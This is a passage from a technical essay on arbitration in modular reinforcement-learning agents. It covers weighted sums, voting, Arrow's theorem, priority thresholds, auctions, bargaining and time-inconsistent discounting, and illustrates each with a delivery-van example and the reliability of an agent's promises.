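With equal weights of 1, a weighted sum gives the three roads totals of 11, 17 and 12. This rule's weakness is that the values need a common unit. If a programmer makes the speed subsystem's rewards ten times as large, it values the roads at 100, 90 and 20, the totals become 101, 98 and 30, and the van takes the main road. If the safety rewards grow tenfold instead, the totals are 20, 89 and 102, and the van takes the side streets. Either way, the subsystem with the larger numbers determines the choice, and the van takes the road it ranks highest. Testing that subsystem by itself would not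 reveal the problem, because it still ranks the roads in the same order.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The food subsystem received 1 for eating and −0.1 for any other step, while the wolf subsystem received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step. They judged the rabbit by a separate score that did not depend on these rewards. When they multiplied the wolf subsystem's rewards by ten, the rabbit that added the subsystems' Q-values settled at a lower score. Their interest was in agents assembled from parts written by different programmers, who have no reason to use the same reward scale.

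A designer who notices the change can divide the weight by ten. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) instead train the arbiter to find the weights. In each situation it gives every subsystem a weight between 0 and 1, and it learns from an overall reward that need not equal the sum of the subsystems' rewards. They report that this arbiter worked well with mismatched scales. On the Atari game Qbert, it played about as well as a standard deep Q-network after less training.

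If the weights are constant, an outsider can predict what the van will do from the weights and the subsystems' values, provided both are in known units. Learned weights vary with the situation, so past weights may be a poor guide to future ones. The overall reward is then a better basis for prediction, to the extent that training has made the arbiter pursue it.

### Letting the strongest preference win

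Some arbiters give control to one subsystem at a time. Gupta and colleagues describe two ways to choose that subsystem. In Top-Q, each subsystem submits its highest-valued action with its value, and the arbiter selects the action with the highest value overall. In W-learning, the arbiter gives control to the subsystem that would lose most if the agent did not take that subsystem's highest-valued action.

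Top-Q can give control to a subsystem that has little at stake. Suppose a cost subsystem values the three roads at 20, 19.9 and 19.8. Its top value beats the 10 that speed and safety each submit, although it would lose at most 0.2 if another subsystem chose the road. W-learning avoids this mistake by comparing losses. Between speed and safety alone, speed would lose 8 if the van took the side streets and safety would lose 9 if the van took the main road, so safety wins and the van takes the side streets.

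Neither method can find the ring road, where speed loses only 1 and safety only 2 compared with their favourite routes. Gupta and colleagues criticise every rule that gives one subsystem complete control for missing such compromises. These rules also remain sensitive to scale. If speed's rewards are multiplied by ten, its potential loss becomes 80 and it wins easily.

Control can also switch abruptly from one subsystem to another. Suppose a school closes for the summer and the main road's value to the safety subsystem rises from 1 to 3. Safety now stands to lose 7, less than speed's 8, so the van moves from the side streets to the main road. Under a weighted sum it would have stayed on the ring road throughout. To predict what such a van will do, a customer needs to know how close the two potential losses are, because when they are nearly equal, a small change in circumstances can reverse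 the van's behaviour.

### Majority voting

Voting avoids the problem of units because the subsystems submit only rankings. With two subsystems it mostly produces ties, so consider three:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Main road | Ring road | Side streets |
| Cost | Ring road | Side streets | Main road |
| Safety | Side streets | Main road | Ring road |

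Two of the three subsystems prefer the main road to the ring road, two prefer the ring road to the side streets, and two prefer the side streets to the main road. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each subsystem's ranking is consistent.

The arbiter can still get a result by holding a vote between two roads and then putting the winner against the third, but the order of the votes decides the outcome, because the road left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between the main road and the ring road, the main road wins and then loses to the side streets. If it is between the ring road and the side streets, the van ends up on the main road. If it is between the side streets and the main road, the van ends up on the ring road.

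A subsystem may also gain by voting against its own ranking. If the first vote is between the main road and the ring road, sincere votes lead to the side streets, which the speed subsystem ranks last. If the speed subsystem votes for the ring road in the first round instead, the ring road wins both rounds and the subsystem gets its second choice. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every deterministic voting rule that can select any of three or more options sometimes rewards insincere voting, unless a single voter always determines the outcome. A subsystem trained to earn reward through its votes may exploit such opportunities even if nobody programmed it to mislead the arbiter, while one that simply reports what it has learned won't.

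*Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies voting methods to whole policies rather than individual actions. These methods include approval voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. Since there are usually infinitely many policies, the method uses volumes in the space of possible behaviour instead of a ranked list. A policy ranks highly for a voter if the voter prefers it to a large share of that space.

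Forecasting the outcome of a vote requires the subsystems' rankings, the voting method and, where majority preferences may form a cycle, the order of the votes. Even if most subsystems prefer keeping a promise to one alternative, a third option may beat both.

### Arrow's theorem and comparable values

The voting cycle is an instance of a more general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In 2006, as Simpkins and Isbell recount, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied this reasoning to agents made of subsystems, treating the agent as a society and its choice of action as a social choice. They wanted an arbiter to have five properties:

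- *Universality*: it can handle any possible set of subsystems.
- *Unanimity*: if every subsystem prefers an action, the arbiter selects it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: in the usual form, the arbiter's ranking of two actions depends only on how the subsystems rate those two.
- *Scale invariance*: rescaling any subsystem's Q-values does not change the arbiter's choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no subsystem gets its way all the time.

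No arbiter can have all five properties when there are three or more actions. This is a theorem, but how much it matters depends on whether an agent needs scale invariance. Plain addition lacks only that property, as the van example showed when the speed rewards grew tenfold. It accepts any set of values, ranks one action above another if every subsystem does, compares two actions using only their own values, and makes no subsystem a dictator.

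The impossibility disappears once the subsystems' values are comparable. If speed and safety both measure outcomes in euros, a tenfold increase in either value means the stakes really are ten times higher, and the arbiter ought to respond. The Pac-Boy subsystems also had a common unit, because their rewards all came from one game's scoring system. The theorem is a serious obstacle for agents built from separately written parts, or whose parts serve people who disagree about how to compare their interests. It doesn't show that every agent with several objectives must choose incoherently.

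Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed giving up non-dictatorship by adding a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides which subsystem to obey. They did not specify how it would decide. Simpkins and Isbell proposed a method called Arbi-Q, in which this module, the arbiter, learns to decide. Its action is to pick a subsystem, whose preferred action the agent then carries out, and it learns from a separately written reward for the agent as a whole. In the rabbit's world, the arbiter learned to obey the wolf subsystem when the wolf was close and the food subsystem otherwise. Multiplying the wolf rewards by ten did not lower the agent's score.

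Gupta and colleagues, who also tested Arbi-Q, report that earlier approaches performed significantly worse when scales differed, so Arbi-Q may be less robust with deep networks than in a small grid. It also misses compromises because it follows one subsystem at a time. But a single arbiter with a known reward makes things simpler for an outsider, since that reward determines which of the actions offered by the subsystems the arbiter learns to prefer.

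### Strict priority

Another way to avoid trading one objective against another is to rank them. The subsystem with the highest priority rules out actions that score too low on its objective, and the next one chooses among those that remain. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for robots, whose possible movements form a continuous range instead of a short list.

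Each subsystem i above the lowest has a threshold ε, the largest shortfall from its best action that it will tolerate. It permits an action a in situation s if

$$\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\varepsilon_i$$

Let cᵢ be 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. With n subsystems, the arbiter scores each action by

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln c_i(s,a)+Q_n(s,a)$$

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a permitted action keeps the lowest subsystem's value. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as its argument falls to 0, so no advantage elsewhere can compensate for an action being forbidden. A single number can therefore represent a strict ranking, but only if some scores can be infinitely bad, which a finite weighted sum does not allow.

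Suppose safety has priority in the van, and the permitted shortfall from the best safety value is 2. The side streets have a safety value of 10 and the ring road 8, so both are permitted, but the main road is not. The method then chooses between the permitted routes at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their speed values. These are 9 for the ring road and 2 for the side streets, so the ring road is about 1,100 times as likely to be chosen. Lowering the permitted shortfall to 1 would leave only the side streets, and raising it to 9 would permit the main road as well.

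Multiplying speed's rewards by ten can't make a forbidden road permissible, but multiplying safety's rewards by ten changes the outcome, because the ring road then falls 20 short of safety's best value and the threshold of 2 excludes it. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that designers must set the thresholds by hand, on the scale of Q-values that may be hard to estimate. They suggest examining the values in a few important situations and choosing thresholds that exclude the unwanted actions.

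The order of training matters as well. The system learns the highest-priority task first, then learns each lower one within the limits already set. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. When the researchers combined two separately trained subsystems without further training, the agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U. The navigation subsystem had learned its values as if it could drive straight through the obstacle. The subsystems that create an attractor make a similar mistake when they plan on moves that the agent won't make. After the navigation subsystem was retrained on data it had already collected, the agent drove out of the U and around it.

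Rietz and colleagues compared their method with five alternatives, including one that added Q-values and one that penalised violations of the priority. Only their method kept collisions at zero while learning to navigate. Some of the others reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. The method also kept a simulated robot arm with nine controllable dimensions out of a forbidden region.

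Strict priority is easier for an outsider to check than a weighted sum. Someone who only needs to know that the van will stay off the main road can check the safety subsystem's values and its threshold, and ignore speed and cost. However, the check has to cover the whole journey, because the tolerance applies at every step. By a standard bound, a shortfall of up to 2 per step can add up to 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9. A promise about a single steering decision is therefore easier to verify this way than a promise about the parcel's condition on arrival.

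### Auctions

An auction lets priorities vary with urgency. Each subsystem submits an action and a bid, and the highest bidder controls the agent for a while. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) illustrates the idea with a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Requests appear and disappear as hungry cats move around, and the designers can add or remove a subsystem for each request without retraining the rest.

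If subsystems give up nothing when they bid, they can gain by exaggerating. In the van example, speed gets 10 on the main road and 2 on the side streets, so control is worth 8 to it. Control is worth 9 to safety. If both bid what control is worth to them, safety wins. Speed can win by raising its bid to 10, so training that rewards speed for the outcome will favour higher bids. Safety will also learn to bid higher, until both always bid the maximum and the winner is decided by chance.

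Shabadi and Mallik therefore deduct a share ρ of the bid from the winner's reward. A subsystem that values control at G gains G − ρb by winning with a bid of b. At ρ = 0.5, a winning bid of 17 reduces the reward by 8.5. Safety would still gain 0.5 by winning with that bid, but speed would lose 0.5. Safety can therefore outbid speed, which has no incentive to match the bid.

The subsystem with the most to gain provably wins in any pure Nash equilibrium, a set of definite bids in which no bidder can do better by changing only its own. The proof requires that the largest possible bid cost more than control is worth to any subsystem, and that the leading subsystem's gain exceed every other's by more than ρ. The van meets both conditions if bids can go up to 20, because the top bid then costs 10 and the gains differ by 1. The theorem does not guarantee that bids equal true values.

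An alternative is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. If winning is worth 8 to speed but it bids 10 against safety's 9, it wins and pays 9, so exaggerating leaves it worse off. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) uses this kind of auction to allocate network capacity in data centres among competing streams of data. A stream's honest bid is how much sending now would improve its prospects. The argument for honesty covers only a single auction, and the streams bid repeatedly, so the system adds restrictions to prevent any stream from profiting by influencing future prices.

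In tests on the cat shelter and two Atari games, Shabadi and Mallik's agents did substantially better than agents with one policy for all objectives. But holding auctions too often makes the agent switch back and forth, a low limit on bids makes control nearly random, and a high charge discourages bidding.

Even a well-tuned auction gives control to one subsystem at a time. The van would take the side streets, with a combined value of 12, instead of the ring road, with a combined value of 17. Subsystems that share an interest can also lose because they bid separately. If cost and speed each gained 6 from the same road, a safety subsystem that gained 9 from another road would outbid them both, even though their combined gain would be 12.

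The auction in *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023) adds a budget for each of two subsystems. The higher bidder chooses the action and pays its bid to the other, which prevents either from being shut out indefinitely. The budgets also make the agent's behaviour depend on earlier auctions. A safety subsystem that has just spent heavily to get the van past a school may be unable to win at the next junction. To predict the van's behaviour, a customer would need to know each subsystem's remaining budget as well as how much it has at stake.

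### Bargaining and coalitions of goals

In a bargain, the subsystems settle on a plan that each prefers to some fallback, such as leaving the van parked. The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the subsystems' gains over the fallback and choosing the plan with the largest product. If a parked van is worth 0 to both subsystems, the products for the three roads are 10, 72 and 20, so they agree on the ring road. Multiplying speed's values by ten changes the products to 100, 720 and 200 but doesn't change the choice.

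Nash's rule is scale-invariant because it gives up the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. Its choice between two roads also depends on the fallback, which is what the van does if the subsystems fail to agree. If the fallback is the side streets, the safety subsystem already has its best outcome, and the van takes the side streets. A designer who sets the fallback can therefore determine the outcome without changing any of the objectives.

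A bargain is efficient if no alternative would help one subsystem without hurting another. It is a standard result that, when the subsystems can bargain over every plan and over lotteries between plans, any efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of their values. For example, if the two weights add up to 1, the ring road has the highest weighted sum for any speed weight between 2/9 and 7/8. An agent that permanently fixes suitable weights is then an example of the fixed-weight baseline.

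The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that this is the right model for agents whose goals compete for influence. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and are aware of their situation. They bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the agent's aims more systematic. Outside incentives shift their bargaining positions. A goal that gained influence early could keep it even after other goals became much better at pursuing their ends. Ngo calls these ideas speculative, and the post contains no formal model or experiment.

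The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that bargains between agents needn't satisfy the axioms of expected utility. One of these, the independence axiom, implies that an agent never strictly prefers a coin toss between two plans to either plan. Suppose two subsystems each want a van's ten spare hours, and each values every hour equally. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities gives all ten hours to the subsystem with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division gets the same score, so the slightest extra incentive could give one subsystem all the hours. The subsystems might want their coalition to value a fair division for its own sake, but no choice of weights can express that.

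Defenders of the single utility maximiser can reasonably reply to this example that a fair lottery should satisfy subsystems that value hours linearly, and that most real goals have diminishing returns. If each subsystem's value is the square root of its hours, equal weights give each five hours. Bargaining over the weights can then address fairness before the agent starts to act.

Enforcement is the more serious difficulty. The loser of a coin toss would like to back out, and if one party controls the merged agent, the other has to trust it to keep counting both interests. Ngo argues that parties who lack this trust will sensibly keep some power of their own, even if that is less efficient. They need incentive-compatible procedures, under which following the rules honestly is each party's best strategy. For example, if one party cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the first has a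 reason to cut evenly whether or not anyone trusts it.

The parties could jointly build a successor, check that its program contains the agreed weights, and hand over all their resources to it. This could work for programs with explicit goals, but it is much harder for neural networks, because nobody can read their goals directly from the code. The arrangement also rewards exaggeration. A party that claims to find anything less than eight hours worthless may get eight hours, and might even rewrite its own goals to make the claim true.

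How much this matters depends on where the subsystems come from. An engineer who writes both of the van's subsystems can fix the weights, so neither has to trust the other. Ngo's problem arises when an agent's goals emerge from training and nobody has the authority or knowledge to set the terms between them. An outsider then has to know the terms of the current bargain, the fallback if it fails and what would reopen it. The outsider's offers may reopen it, because a bribe to one subsystem changes what it can demand from the others.

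### Unanimity and vetoes

Under a unanimity rule, every subsystem has a veto, so the arbiter keeps the current state unless someone proposes a change that no subsystem objects to. John Wentworth used this rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019) to explain behaviour that looks inconsistent from outside. In his example, an agent has no fixed preference between pepperoni and mushroom pizza, but won't swap whichever it has for the other.

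Economists call such preferences incomplete. A committee can explain them. One member loses utility if the agent gives up the pepperoni and another loses utility if it gives up the mushrooms, so each blocks one of the swaps. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any consistent set of preferences. One option counts as better than another only if it is at least as good for every member, and the smallest committee that reproduces all the agent's preferences has as many members as the agent's ranking has independent dimensions.

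The same applies to the van's choice of roads. A van on the main road stays there because moving to the ring road would reduce speed's value from 10 to 9. A van on the side streets stays there because any move would reduce safety's value. But nobody can lead the van through a series of trades that returns it to where it started with less money, because every trade needs the consent of all its subsystems.

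The later objection is that such a committee has a reason to give up its vetoes in advance. Suppose the van starts each day on the main road or the side streets with equal probability. If it always stays put, the speed subsystem can expect (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the safety subsystem (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. If they agree beforehand that the van will always move to the ring road, speed gets 9 and safety 8. Both should accept this agreement before they know the starting point, even though one of them will want to veto the move each morning. A committee that can bind itself will therefore tend to become an agent with complete preferences, and vetoes will last only where the committee cannot bind itself. A later review on the page of *Why Subagents?* concedes that the post deals only with choices whose results are certain, which excludes the kind of uncertainty that makes the agreement attractive.

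Under a unanimity rule, an outsider judging an agent's promises most needs to know its current policy. The agent can keep a promise to maintain that policy if at least one subsystem will block each tempting alternative. To keep a promise to change the policy, it needs every subsystem to consent when the time comes, or a prior agreement that none of them can revoke.

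## Why priorities change between promise and performance

An agent whose subsystems forecast correctly and whose arbiter adds their values with constant weights can also break a promise if its objectives have different discount factors. The fixed-weight baseline had a single discount factor, which is convenient but not always realistic. A delivery firm may care much more about this week's revenue than next month's, but almost as much about a lawsuit a year away as about one now.

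### Play today, work tomorrow

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a small example of an agent that chooses every day between work and play. Its play objective pays 0.5 for a day of play, with a discount factor of 0.5. Its work objective pays 0.3 for a day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals, each with a weight of 1:

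| Plan | Play objective | Work objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, so the agent plays. The next day the numbers are the same, so the best plan is again to play for one day and then work. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

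The preference reverses because the agent discounts future play more steeply than future work. Today, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3. For tomorrow, the agent multiplies the value of playing by 0.5 and the value of working by 0.9, which gives 0.25 for playing and 0.27 for working. It therefore prefers working tomorrow by 0.02, but once tomorrow arrives, it prefers playing by 0.2. Neither objective changes, and an agent with only one of them would always play or always work.

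The agent still plays today even if it has noticed the pattern and expects to play from tomorrow on, whatever it does now. Working today is then worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.80, while playing today is worth 1.00. To choose work, it would need some reason to think that working today makes work tomorrow more likely, which is the kind of self-trust that people call willpower.

Unequal discount factors lead the agent to break a promise only if the ranking of two actions flips as the day to act approaches. If a day of play had a reward of only 0.2, work would rank higher both in advance and on the day, and the agent would keep every promise to work.

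### Relying on the agent's word

Suppose a client rents a workshop for 1 each time the agent announces that it will work the next day, and earns 3 if the agent does work. Over ten days, the client would make 20 if the agent kept its word each time. But the agent never works, so the client loses 10 in rent.

Each of the ten announcements is sincere, because every evening the agent ranks working the next day above playing. This makes the agent harder to judge than the delivery agent in the trust game, which planned to speed from the start, as the shop could have discovered by inspecting its plan. This agent's plan matches its promise, so to foresee the failure the client has to know the two discount factors and work out how the agent will rank working and playing when the day comes.

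The agent also has more to gain from a binding commitment than the client might expect. If it would otherwise play forever, a device that made it work from tomorrow on would be worth 3.20 − 1.00 = 2.20 to it today. A fine of slightly more than 0.2 for each day of play would be enough to make it work, provided the agent incurs the fine that same day. The agent would accept a contract with this fine as long as the contract started tomorrow.

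### Why the discount factors have to be equal

One might suspect that adding the two values was simply the wrong way to combine them. Pitis shows that the problem is more general, starting from four requirements:

- *Expected utility*: each objective, and the agent as a whole, ranks prospects consistently and values a lottery by the average value of its outcomes. These are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
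- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent prefers an action followed by one plan to the same action followed by another plan exactly when, after taking the action, it prefers the first plan to the second.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every objective rates two prospects equally, so does the agent.
- *Technical conditions*: the method of combination works for any set of objectives, and every objective can make a difference to the result.

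The impossibility theorem states that no way of combining objectives meets all four requirements if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences depend only on its present situation, not on how it got there.

The proof uses two earlier results. Expected utility and dynamic consistency together imply that a plan's value is an immediate reward plus a discounted future value:

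$$V(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\gamma(s,a)\,V(s',\Pi)$$

Here Π is the plan that follows action a, and s′ is the next situation. This holds for each objective with its own discount factor, and for the agent as a whole with a discount factor γ_Σ. The other result is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Given expected utility and Pareto indifference, the agent's value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant:

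$$V_\Sigma=c+\sum_i w_iV_i$$

The contradiction comes from calculating the same difference in two ways. Suppose there are three plans starting tomorrow, worth 10, 4 and 0 to the play objective and 0, 4 and 10 to the work objective. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the first plan and a 40 per cent chance of the third is worth 6 to play and 4 to work. Compared with the second plan, the lottery is 2 better for play and no different for work.

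The agent can compute today's value of that advantage in two ways. Using Harsanyi's formula, it adds the objectives' values as they stand today. The play objective discounts the difference to 0.5 × 2, so the lottery is ahead by w_play × 0.5 × 2. The agent can also take tomorrow's advantage, w_play × 2, and discount it by its own factor, γ_Σ, which gives γ_Σ × w_play × 2. The two results are equal only if γ_Σ is 0.5.

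Now change the lottery to a 40 per cent chance of the first plan and 60 per cent of the third. It is worth 4 to play and 6 to work, so only the work objective distinguishes it from the middle plan. The same calculation now requires γ_Σ to be 0.9. In general,

$$w_1\gamma_1=w_1\gamma_\Sigma\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2=w_2\gamma_\Sigma$$

and since neither weight is zero, both objectives must have the agent's discount factor.

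A designer could respond by giving every subsystem the same discount factor. This restores consistency but may change what the agent does. With any common factor and equal weights, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3 every day, so the agent would always play. It would work only if the designer also raised the work objective's weight to more than 5/3 of the play objective's. When the objectives belong to different people, choosing a common factor means overriding how at least one of them discounts the future. Pitis raises the possibility of an objectively correct discount factor that everyone should use, but leaves the question open.

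### Updating the weights

The other way out is to let the agent's preferences depend on its history. Pitis proves that all four requirements can hold together if the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step:

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,\gamma_i$$

After the first day of play, the weights of play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Always working is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. The agent therefore works, as it said it would.

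The new totals are the two best totals in the table minus the 0.5 that the agent has already collected. With the updated weights, the agent therefore compares tomorrow's options exactly as it compared them today. With constant weights, each objective's valuation restarts each day, so the impatient objective regains the influence it had lost through discounting.

The ratio of the work weight to the play weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day. After ten days, work counts about 357 times as much as play. The theorem fixes only this ratio, not the agent's overall discount factor, and Pitis warns against adopting a value for that factor merely because it seems to work.

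The combined reward is no longer Markovian, which means it depends on more than the present situation and action. For example, a day of play adds 0.5 to the total at the start and much less later. Storing the entire history would quickly become impractical, but the agent only needs to store each objective's current multiplier.

A promise from this agent is credible to anyone who knows the rule and the multipliers, at least as far as its own preferences are concerned. The commitment then depends on the stored multipliers. If a restart or a software update reset them to 1, the agent would take another day off. A client would want to know where the agent stores its multipliers and who can change them.

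### Early preferences and later ones

If each day's plan has to agree with the previous day's, the first day's preferences determine every later plan. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship. It may suit a client who has relied on a promise, but it will not suit an owner whose needs have changed.

Pitis finds faults in some alternatives. One is to treat each day's version of the agent as a separate person and give every version some weight. But with infinitely many days and bounded values, some finite stretch at the beginning still decides the rest. Another is to choose the best policy that does the same thing every day, which is to work forever. That policy is worth 3.00 to the first day's agent, who could have had 3.20 from playing once, and no later version gains from that loss.

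He then proposes two compromises. In the first, *N-step commitment*, the agent updates its weights for N steps and then resets them. The procrastinator plays on the first day of each period and works on the others. Because the first day's agent discounts later days, it values this plan nearly as much as permanent commitment. It prefers one day of play followed by 30 of work to always working, whatever happens afterwards.

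N-step commitment lets a client know in advance which days the agent will work. With N = 30, the agent works 29 days out of 30, and the client can plan around the day it doesn't. Promises that extend past the end of a period remain unreliable. On the last day of a period, the agent will sincerely say that it intends to work the next day, then reset its weights overnight and play.

*Historical discounting* replaces the sudden reset with gradual forgetting. After each step, the agent mixes the updated weight with the weight that the objective would have if the agent started afresh:

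$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;\eta\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}\,y_i+(1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here yᵢ is the current multiplier, wᵢ is the fresh weight, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long the past affects the agent's priorities. At η = 1 the agent follows its first plan forever, and at η = 0 it plans from scratch each day.

In the procrastination example, Pitis finds that any sufficiently high η makes the agent play once and then work for good. If γ_Σ is 0.9, the work multiplier stays at 1, and the agent works whenever the play multiplier is below 0.6. After the first day, the play multiplier is 1 − 4η/9, so the agent starts work on the second day only if η is above 0.9. At η = 0.8, the play multiplier falls to 0.64 and then to 0.49, so the agent breaks its promise once and keeps it from then on. At η = 0.5, it never falls below 0.69 and the agent plays forever, so a small amount of memory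 doesn't help the client in this case.

Pitis also gives figures for an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the original play objective gradually gives way to a taste for occasional play, which pays 0.5 only after a long enough stretch without any and has a discount factor of 0.9. The last column gives the value of each course by the first day's preferences:

| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
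|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

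At η = 0.98, the first day's agent loses only 0.002 compared with permanent commitment, yet the agent still eventually adapts to its new preferences. For a client, η sets roughly how long a promise lasts. A promise of two weeks' work would be safe at 0.90, but one of a month's work would need more than 0.95. These figures, from one calculated example, illustrate the trade-off but don't determine which η would suit a real agent.

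### Groups that discount differently

Economists had found the same problem in households, companies and legislatures. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose the option with the larger total discounted enjoyment. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. If they can have 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options come a day later, they plan to wait for the 15, because 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35 is more than 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13. After a day passes, they face the original choice and take the 10 instead.

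The procrastinator's two objectives reward different activities, whereas Constantine and Patience enjoy the same things and disagree only about waiting. Similarly, two subsystems of a delivery van could agree on how good every outcome is and still make the van's promises unreliable, because one was trained with a lower discount factor.

The couple's joint discount factor for the first day of waiting is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. For the second day it is 0.89/1.3, or about 0.68, and it approaches 0.8 for days far in the future, because only Patience still cares about them. Jackson and Yariv prove that any such weighted sum is biased towards the present if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight on a reward t steps away is proportional to 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting,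 which psychologists have often used to describe individuals' impulsive choices. An outsider who sees only such choices can't tell an agent with many consistent objectives from one with a single inconsistent objective.

Their main theorem covers every method of combining preferences into a collective utility, not only weighted sums. If the members' discount factors differ and the group respects unanimous preferences, it can be time consistent in their sense only if it follows a single member's preferences. They also find that majority voting and other non-dictatorial voting rules produce cycles, like those among the van's three roads, unless the available options are severely restricted.

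In laboratory experiments, participants chose streams of payments for other people whose discount factors differed. About three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. Just under a third chose as if they were maximising the total, while the rest also gave some weight to equality. The experiments did not involve promises, but they suggest that the inconsistency also occurs outside formal models.

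This theorem seems to conflict with Pitis's repair, which makes an agent with several discount factors consistent without a dictator among its objectives. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain how both can be right. They separate three properties:

- *Time consistency*: if the group prefers one plan today, it still prefers that plan tomorrow.
- *Time invariance*: the group ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
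- *Stationarity*: on any given date, delaying two options equally does not change their ranking.

Any two of these properties imply the third. A non-dictatorial group with unequal discount factors can't have stationarity, so it has to give up either time consistency or time invariance. According to Millner and Heal, Jackson and Yariv implicitly assume time invariance, which leaves inconsistency as the only possibility. A group that drops time invariance can be consistent if its weights change with the date τ as follows:

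$$w_i(\tau)=\frac{w_i(0)\,\gamma_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\gamma_j^{\tau}}$$

This is Pitis's rule with the weights scaled to add up to 1. After one day, Constantine's share is 0.5/1.3, or about 38 per cent, and the couple sticks to its decision to wait.

Millner and Heal argue that time invariance is often undesirable. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at the age of 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends her share much faster. Ten years later, a planner with constant weights would have a reason to take some of Bertha's remaining money and give it to Ada. The sisters therefore could not rely on a promise that the division was final, and both would have an incentive to spend early. A planner who keeps to the time-consistent weights would have no reason to revise the division.

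A counterpart faces a similar choice between time-invariant and time-consistent agents. A time-invariant agent is easy to describe because it applies the same rule on every date, but it may not carry out the plans it announces. A time-consistent agent carries out its plans, but a newcomer can't predict its actions without knowing the date from which it counts time.

### Principals with different forecasts

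Weights may also have to change because the people an agent serves disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how two parties, such as a couple buying a household robot or two countries sharing an AI system, should set the machine's priorities. He looks for a Pareto optimal policy, which is efficient in the same sense as a bargain between subsystems. Each party judges policies by its own beliefs before the machine acts.

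*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

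A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because the colour doesn't affect how it scores the options. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob does if r is below 1/3, and they share if r is in between. Critch and Russell also rule out using the colour to break ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, because one party would still do worse than under the bet.

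The weights instead have to follow the evidence. The robot multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that this party gave to what the robot has observed:

$$w_i(t)\;\propto\;w_i(0)\;P_i(\text{observations up to }t\mid\text{actions so far})$$

If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Alice now has 0.9 of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If the two had forecast a second observation with the same probabilities and Alice was right again, the ratio would be 81 to 1.

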